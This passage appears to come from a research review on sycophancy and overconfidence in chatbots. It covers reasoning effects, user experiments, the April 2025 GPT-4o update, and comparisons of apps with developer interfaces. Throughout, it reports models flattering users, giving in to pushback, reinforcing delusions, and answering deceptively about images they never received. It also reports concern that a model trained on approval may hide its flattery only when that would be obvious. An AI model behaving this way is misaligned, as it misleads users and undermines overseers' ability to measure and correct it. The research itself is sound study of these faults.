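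Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, also argue that long reasoning causes overconfidence, but their evidence is weak. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest, at 0.015, with the longest reasoning. They also report that confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every reasoning length. These two results can't both be right, because ECE is never smaller than the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

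Reasoning may do little to change a model's initial confidence. Sarfati and colleagues compared the immediate answers of a 32-billion-parameter version of their forecasting model with its answers after reasoning. Its stated confidence was nearly the same, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. On about two-thirds of questions, reasoning increased the probability of the answer that was already ahead. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and strengthened it 72% of the time. Reasoning therefore acted rather like a lower temperature in this model, but the model's training was specialised, so an ordinary chatbot may behave differently.

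*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning generally made final answers less sycophantic. In some cases, though, the model still agreed with the user and supported its answer with one-sided arguments or faulty calculations, which could make the sycophancy harder for the user to detect.

Reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will act on what it has worked out. When models in the SPINE test gave in, 50% to 89% of the reasoning the researchers analysed still contained the correct position. In one conversation about whether traffic lights detect cars by weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and planned a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

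How long a model reasons seems to matter less than whether it reasons at all. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that reason about images and found only a weak correlation between reasoning length and sycophancy, positive in some models and negative in others. But models may reason longer on harder questions, which could hide a real effect. A better test would give one model the same questions and objections while changing only its reasoning budget.

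## Experiments with users and interface design

An interface can affect overconfidence and flattery in three ways. It can make an answer look more or less certain, for example by showing a confidence figure. It can collect ratings that developers later use in training. It can also set defaults, such as the chatbot's personality or whether memory is on, which change the text the model receives.

A "high confidence" badge beside "Rome is farther north" may make the sentence more persuasive without changing it. If the user picks a supportive personality from a menu, the chatbot may write a different and worse answer. Tests of a model's output can detect the worse answer, but detecting the badge's effect requires tests with users.

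For confidence, both effects fit on one scale. Let *U* be the average chance that users give an answer of being right, *M* the model's own average probability, and *A* the accuracy. Then

$$U - A = (U - M) + (M - A)$$

Suppose users think a chatbot's answers are 90% likely to be right, the model's probabilities average 70%, and 60% of the answers are right. The users are overconfident by 30 percentage points, of which 10 come from the model's miscalibration. The other 20 are the difference between the model's probabilities and the users' estimates, which includes the effects of wording, display, and users' prior beliefs about chatbots.

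### What users think the model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. The 301 participants, all in the United States, read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's probabilities.

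When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had a much higher calibration error than the models' probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated the models' accuracy. Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' probabilities. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt that was missing from the explanations.

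Users may overestimate chatbots less in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who reasonably expects a chatbot to do better than that will overestimate its accuracy on these questions.

In a second experiment, the explanations sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and came in three lengths. Participants were more confident when the explanation sounded surer, and also when it was longer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The extra text did not help participants spot errors (AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest). Training that favours long answers could therefore make users more confident without changing the model's accuracy or its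 stated confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" on a low-probability answer. Participants' estimates were better calibrated in these cases and separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. Their own answers did not become more accurate, because they rarely knew enough to improve on the model's. The analysis selected cases from existing data, so it is weaker evidence than a trial of a chatbot that adjusts its wording to match its probability for each answer.

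The study does not show why the ordinary explanations sounded too sure. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that RLHF may reward convincing explanations, or that a model that has committed to an answer then produces text that supports it.

### Figures, labels and highlighted words

An interface could show the model's confidence beside its answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prewritten AI answers, half of which were wrong. Everyone saw the same answer text. One group saw no uncertainty display, and the others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red highlighting on uncertain words.

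| Display | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Highlighting doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often, the opposite of what a designer would want from a warning. The single score and the diagram left agreement about the same but made people less sure of their own answers. People who saw the diagram also ran web searches on fewer questions, about 25% compared with 34% in the group with no display. None of the displays significantly affected accuracy.

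The confidence scores themselves may be part of the problem. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used ordinary methods of estimating uncertainty, which often assign high confidence to wrong answers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved accuracy, trust and satisfaction. Displaying confidence scores cannot correct a badly calibrated model and may make its mistakes more convincing.

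In a much larger experiment, people readily accepted labels that had nothing to do with the truth. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chat about plant care, a physics problem or a drug dose, with an answer that was either right or wrong. Some participants saw no indicator, and others saw a confidence label, a percentage, a speech bubble, source icons, or source icons with a sentence about how well the sources agreed. The researchers assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

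Among people who saw a confidence indicator, high confidence raised the perceived accuracy of an answer from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Whether the answer was correct made almost exactly the same difference. Both effects are small, and the type of indicator mattered even less. After correction for multiple comparisons, perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between types, or between any type and no indicator.

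Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the effect of the indicators on trust disappeared and trust depended overwhelmingly on correctness, though it fell further after a high-confidence indicator than after a low-confidence one. A chatbot that is often confidently wrong could therefore lose its users' trust, but only if they find out about the errors.

People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or matched its source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

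Expressing uncertainty in words has similar problems. Villavicencio and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues, who found that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement that "there is uncertainty." They also cite Metzger and colleagues, who found that disclaimers about a model's limitations can reduce excessive trust. But reducing trust in every answer doesn't by itself help users decide which answers to trust. In one experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

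### What affirmation does to users and their ratings

Experiments on flattery usually vary the answer itself. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two, participants imagined being in a personal conflict that a Reddit community had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

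After the live chats, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 1.5 to 2 points for feeling in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair. Participants also rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chats they said they were more likely to return to the affirming chatbot.

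Two other comparisons tested the presentation of the reply separately from its content. A warm, humanlike style had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make repairs. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. The AI label lowered ratings of quality and trust, but affirmation influenced people's judgment equally under both labels. A notice that an answer comes from AI may therefore make users more sceptical of the chatbot without protecting them from its flattery.

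Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval. Their figures therefore combine any harm from affirmation with any benefit from criticism. The ratings are similarly ambiguous, since people may have liked being affirmed, disliked being criticised, or both.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political conversations with 3,285 participants and four language models. People preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones that challenged their views. Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants who used the sycophantic chatbots also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy,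 and they considered these chatbots unbiased.

Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, whereas validation made the conversation more enjoyable. If that is right, a developer could remove much of the harm by having the chatbot present both sides of the evidence, and still keep some of the friendliness that users like.

### Personality settings and user approval

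A personality menu lets users choose how a chatbot behaves. If the menu works by changing the system prompt, an experiment that assigns people to different prompts comes close to testing it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one with no added instructions, one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one instructed to be strongly sycophantic. They ran benchmarks on each version, then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of them. The last two columns show how much higher people rated each version than the accuracy-first one, on five-point scales.

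| Version | Accuracy after repeated pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| No added instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All four versions scored 53% to 54% on ordinary test questions, so the instructions changed how the model responded to pressure, not its underlying knowledge. Users' ratings did not show which instructions made the answers worse. Users rated the version that gave up nearly all its correct answers about the same as the ordinary one, and they rated the most accurate version lowest.

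However, people rated different answers from the ones that produced the accuracy scores. They discussed a four-day working week, social media moderation and single-use plastics, topics that have no answer key. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately from agreement. Their results therefore do not show that users prefer wrong answers, and a version that disagreed more warmly might have earned better ratings.

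In a second study, 198 other people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. In a product with a menu, users choose their own setting. If people who already want agreement pick the most agreeable personality, the average effect from random assignment could underestimate the effect on them.

Memory settings also act through the text that the model receives, such as the memory profiles in Jain and colleagues' experiment. A company's choice to turn memory on by default determines how many users have such text added to their chats. Counting the text's effect under both the interface and the system prompt would overstate the effect of both layers.

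### More flattery than users want

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether users' ratings of a chatbot rise steadily with flattery. If they did, developers who followed the ratings would keep making their chatbots more sycophantic. The experiment had 1,510 participants and covered 30 kinds of decision, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to interpret evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided with no chatbot, after a chat with an ordinary one, or after a chat with one instructed to support their leaning.

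The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. The extra instruction increased this to 77%. People found the chatbot with this instruction slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though this last difference was only marginally significant. These effects are tiny, but an endless rise in flattery would require people to like the more flattering chatbot more, not less.

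In the experiment, people who used the ordinary chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer to people with the opposite leaning than those who had no chatbot did. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected people with opposite leanings to move further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot produced no significant change in either direction. Sycophancy thus cancelled most of the chatbot's moderating effect, but did not make people more extreme than they would have been without a chatbot.

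This is consistent with the *Science* experiments, which compared affirmation with criticism and had no group without a chatbot. Deciding how to invest also differs from deciding whether to apologise. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that in Rathje and colleagues' study, standard models did not affect political attitudes, and only models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did. The strongest findings about harm may therefore depend on what the chatbot was compared with.

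Together, the ratings suggest that approval rises as a chatbot moves from criticism to the mild agreement of current models, then levels off. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have matched the level of sycophancy users like best.

### From liking to rating to training

Cheng and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which users like affirming answers and rate them highly, developers train on these ratings, and the next model affirms users even more. The type of evidence differs for each link.

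| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People rate affirming answers above critical ones | Cheng and colleagues; Rathje and colleagues | Tested by random assignment |
| They do the same with the buttons in a product | Ratings in surveys | Inferred |
| Developers train on those ratings | Companies' own accounts | Documented for OpenAI |
| Training on the ratings makes the model more sycophantic | Experiments with other preference data | Inferred for button ratings |
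| The more sycophantic model earns still higher ratings | Naveed and Fain; Conlon and Schwardmann | Tested, and not supported above current levels |

The second link is less certain than it looks because every participant in the experiments answered a survey, whereas users of a product can ignore the feedback buttons, and those who press them may not be typical. Votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two answers, do show a preference for answers that agree with invalid moral and personal claims, but those users chose to visit a site for comparing models.

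On the fourth link, the effect of preference tuning varied with the data, and some datasets reduced capitulation. Ratings that favour affirmation could still have little effect if they make up a small part of the reward. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their standard opening messages to 102 other models and found no significant rise in sycophancy since 2024. This is evidence against a loop that grows stronger with every generation, but it does not rule out one that developers are limiting by other means, or one that had most of its effect before 2024.

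A full test would train two copies of one model, one on users' ratings and the other on independent judges' ratings of the same answers, and then compare how often each gives in to users or flatters them. The timing of the ratings should be tested separately. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people trusted right and wrong answers almost equally when they first read them, but very differently once they knew the truth. Ratings given immediately after reading will therefore tend to reward answers that seem right. Asking again after users have acted on the advice might give developers a better signal, though fewer people would probably reply.

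## Evidence from products in use

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users, and the chatbot became noticeably more sycophantic. This suggests that training on user ratings can increase flattery in a deployed chatbot, but the evidence is limited because OpenAI changed several other things in the same update.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

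OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, then combines the promising ones into a single updated model. It released this update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company had concluded from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous model on Monday.

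OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer post on 2 May named three changes that may have contributed: better use of user feedback, memory, and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not explain how fresher data might have contributed, or at which stage of training it added the data.

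The two posts also describe the ratings differently. According to the first, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback is one of the signals OpenAI normally uses to teach its models. According to the second, the update "introduced" a reward based on that feedback. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but then the cause would be a change in how it used them, not simply that it used them.

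None of OpenAI's checks before release measured sycophancy directly. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally gave good results. So did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because one of its measures was the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would have passed the test.

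### How well OpenAI's account identifies a cause

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and published no ablation to support it. The company reported that each change had looked beneficial individually, but its tests did not track sycophancy, so this does not establish that the changes interacted. Each change could have made the model slightly more sycophantic without anyone noticing, and the combined increase could have become obvious.

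Testing the three named changes in every combination would take eight models, including the old version and the full update. A smaller experiment would leave out one change at a time, which needs only three extra models. If sycophancy fell sharply without the ratings reward, that reward would be a necessary part of the cause. If it fell sharply in all three models, that would point to an interaction between the changes. OpenAI listed the three changes "among others", so even testing all eight models might miss a contributing change.

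The emergency prompt change caused some confusion about the layer at fault. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked at OpenAI, announced the change by saying the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Willison (2025) then published leaked copies of the old and new prompts. The old one told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". According to Willison, OpenAI later confirmed that the line about vibes was not the cause, although anyone comparing the two prompts would probably have blamed it. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer.

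An instruction can reduce a fault that it did not cause. The old line could still have contributed if the updated model followed it more strongly than the previous model did, but OpenAI published nothing that would test this.

Over those few days, ChatGPT seems to have run with all four combinations of model and prompt:

| | Earlier system prompt | Adjusted system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | Before 24 April | After the rollback |
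| Updated model | From the release until Sunday night | From Sunday night until the rollback |

With a sycophancy score for each cell of the table, OpenAI could have separated the effects of the model and the prompt and measured their interaction. It published only descriptions, saying that the prompt change was meant to remove "much of the negative impact" and that the restored model was "more balanced". The table also assumes that OpenAI did not change the prompt when it released the update, which McLaughlin's remark leaves in doubt.

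The rollback is still the best evidence that the fault lay mainly in the trained model. If the new prompt had fixed the problem, OpenAI would have had little reason to spend a day replacing the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that system prompts have a more limited effect than changes in post-training, but gives no figures. The rollback reversed every change in the update at once, so it can't show which of them caused the problem. It is also little help in explaining the flattery that GPT-4o already showed before April, because restoring the old model restored that too.

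Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned in Fortune (2025) that telling a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". So a drop in open praise after the prompt change would not prove that the model had also stopped accepting users' doubtful premises.

### What laboratories have measured since

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. It scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use and included the score in the reward. On an offline test, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests in ChatGPT, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

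Both models ran in the same product, so most of the difference in the live result probably came from the models. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in more than the sycophancy reward, and OpenAI did not report a version of GPT-5 trained without that reward, so we can't tell how much of the difference it caused. If the offline test used the same grader as the training, part of the gain there could also come from GPT-5 learning what that grader rewards.

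Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to find about 38,000 conversations in which people wanted personal advice, among 1 million from claude.ai in March and April 2026. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the advice conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the advice conversations, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

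The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. This suggests that objections make models give way in real use, as they do in controlled experiments. But the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people may push back more in the kinds of conversation where Claude is already prone to agree.

Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship scenarios based on the ways people push back, and used them to train Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Researchers tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, with the earlier replies presented as their own. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and it also improved on other subjects.

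This test keeps the conversation fixed and changes the model, so it comes closer to isolating the model's effect than the survey of live chats does. But the researchers picked conversations in which earlier models had failed, which may make the new models look better than they are. A model with different weaknesses would probably do better in the conversations where its predecessor failed, even if it was no less sycophantic overall. Anthropic also acknowledged that, without a counterfactual, it could not say how much of the reduction came from the new training data.

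Neither company reported how sycophantic the same model is with and without the product's system prompt and memory. OpenAI has published something similar for other behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company runs its harmful-request benchmarks without the product's extra safeguards, to check the underlying model, and continues monitoring after launch. OpenAI also tested conversations about self-harm and violence with one safeguard added, which combines warning signs from several conversations. The same design would work for flattery, with testers running the bare model first and then adding the system prompt, memory and other product layers one at a time.

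Reports on overconfidence in deployed models are scarcer than reports on flattery, and they usually give error rates instead of calibration results. On a set of short factual questions without web access, GPT-5's main model was right 46% of the time, wrong 47% of the time, and declined to answer only about 7%. OpenAI did test the effect of one product feature, web search, by measuring errors with it on and off. GPT-5's reasoning model made less than a fifth as many factual errors as the older o3 in both settings, so search alone can't explain the improvement.

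The same report includes a more direct test of unjustified confidence, in which OpenAI asked models questions about images but removed the images. The older o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time, and GPT-5's reasoning model 9% of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. This is good evidence that a model can learn to admit such limits, but it again compares two whole models. None of these tests measured whether answers given with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time.

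### The app compared with the developer interface

Outsiders can't remove layers from ChatGPT or Claude, but they can send the same questions to the app and to the developer interface, which lacks most of the product's additions. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for seven systems on nine benchmarks, run between March and May 2026. The sycophancy test used 100 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, each paired with a version that reversed who was in the wrong. A model counted as sycophantic if it sided with the poster in both versions.

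| Sided with the poster both times | Developer interface | App |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 32.4% | 29.4% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 15.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.4% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14.2% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Average | 20.9% | 32.8% |

Six of the seven systems were more sycophantic in the app. GPT 5.3 Instant was slightly less so, but the difference was not statistically significant. The average gap of 12 points was more than twice the gap on any other benchmark. Developers who relied on the usual tests would have underestimated how often most of these apps told both sides they were right.

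The researchers ruled out several explanations by switching off memory and chat history, opening a new browser session for each question, and sending each question to the app and the developer interface within seconds of each other. They also turned off web search, or told Gemini not to use it. Memory therefore cannot explain the gap, which could be larger for people who leave memory on.

Wang and colleagues next tried to reproduce the app's behaviour by adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts to the developer interface. Across five systems and all nine benchmarks, the average size of the gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. The effect on sycophancy could have been larger than this average suggests, and the copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. Changing the temperature had no significant effect on accuracy either, but they tested this on only two benchmarks,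 neither of which measured sycophancy.

For the two Gemini rows, the researchers matched Fast and Thinking to the same model in the developer interface, with reasoning set low for Fast and high for Thinking. The two settings were almost equally sycophantic there, but the app added 19 points to Fast and only 8 to Thinking. If the app used the same model, something in the product had a larger effect when the model reasoned less. But companies do not reveal exactly which checkpoint answers a message in the app, so different weights could account for some or all of the 12-point gap.

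An earlier audit found no such gap in open flattery. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT and through the developer versions that OpenAI provides to match ChatGPT. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user with conspiratorial or manic ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants marked each instance of a behaviour and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total strength per turn.

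| | GPT-4o, developer interface | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, developer interface | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open praise or sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

Open flattery depended far more on the model than on whether the researchers used the app or the developer interface. But GPT-4o responded to delusions much more safely in the app. One possible reason is that some of the app's "GPT-4o" replies came from a different model. OpenAI had announced that it might send sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign of this in the developer interface.

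With 14 conversations per column, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in praise, and the two assistants agreed only weakly on what counted as sycophancy. Its models were also older than those in the audit with Reddit posts, and it tested a different behaviour. Together, the two audits show that the app can be better or worse than the developer interface, so no standard correction can predict one's scores from the other's.

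*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that, for both ChatGPT and Gemini, the requests that are blocked differ between the two routes. The news sites ChatGPT cites differ too. The Decoder reported that outlets owned by OpenAI's licensing partner Axel Springer made up about 13% of references in the web version and 2% in the developer interface. Confidence can also differ. In 2024, Proof News asked Claude whether climate change is a hoax. Through the developer interface, Claude declined to answer and cited "reasonable arguments on multiple sides", while the consumer chatbot firmly rejected the idea. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that false balance, a kind of misplaced uncertainty, can appear in one version and not the other.

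### A dispute over election answers

A company may reject an unfavourable result because the testers did not use its consumer product. In 2024, testers reported in the Las Vegas Sun that experts had judged half of AI models' answers to voters' questions inaccurate. The testers had used developer interfaces, and Meta objected that Llama 2 was for developers and that the public would not use it to ask about elections.

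Such an objection is reasonable in principle, because the consumer app and the developer interface can differ considerably. A company could also argue that its app has safeguards the developer interface lacks. Testers could check either argument by putting the same questions to the consumer app on the same dates.

If the app made about as many errors, missing safeguards could not explain most of them. Either the safeguards were active in the app but did little for these questions, or the errors came from something both versions shared, such as the trained model. The error rate would not measure how confidently the chatbot gave its wrong answers.

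### Dated versions and silent updates

Test results depend on the date as much as on the route used to reach the model. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 in the developer interface with another project's August results on the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviours such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions outweighed protective ones such as pushback by about ten to one. By October the protective ones were well ahead, although the model's name, `gpt-5-chat-latest`, had not changed.

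OpenAI points that name at whichever version ChatGPT currently uses. A product name can also refer to different versions over time. OpenAI has published separate safety scores for GPT-5.5 Instant at launch, after a May update and after a June update, so a study that reports only "GPT-5.5 Instant" could be about any of the three.

Public notices don't always identify which layer changed, which limits their use to researchers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates. After GPT-5's release, it announced that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier", with touches such as "Good question", and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a developer could not tell whether the change applied only to ChatGPT or also to the developer interface, and complained that "Great question!"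 was appearing in new places.

Some developer interfaces also offer dated versions, such as `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05`, which are meant to stay the same. An outsider could ask a dated version and the app the same questions every week. Suppose the app's rate of agreement with false claims rises from 20% to 35%, while the dated version's rises from 15% to 18%. The 3-point rise may come from something that affects both, such as a change in the model that grades the answers. If so, subtracting it leaves a 12-point rise specific to the app.

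The 12-point jump could come from a new system prompt, another product layer or a new model behind the same name. If the company also offers a label that always points to its current model, testing that model would help separate these causes. A similar jump there would suggest new weights, while no jump would suggest a change to the system prompt or another product layer. Weekly tests would have been too slow to catch each step of the GPT-4o episode, since only about three days passed between the start of the release and the prompt change.

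Even a well-run comparison of this kind can't separate the effects of the training stages, because outsiders see only finished models. Companies could make such comparisons more informative by showing the exact model version beside each answer in the app. Kirgis and colleagues also ask them to provide a developer interface that matches the app as closely as possible. Researchers could then test the whole product at scale. If the company also let them switch off the product's layers one by one, they could run the ablation that OpenAI did not publish.
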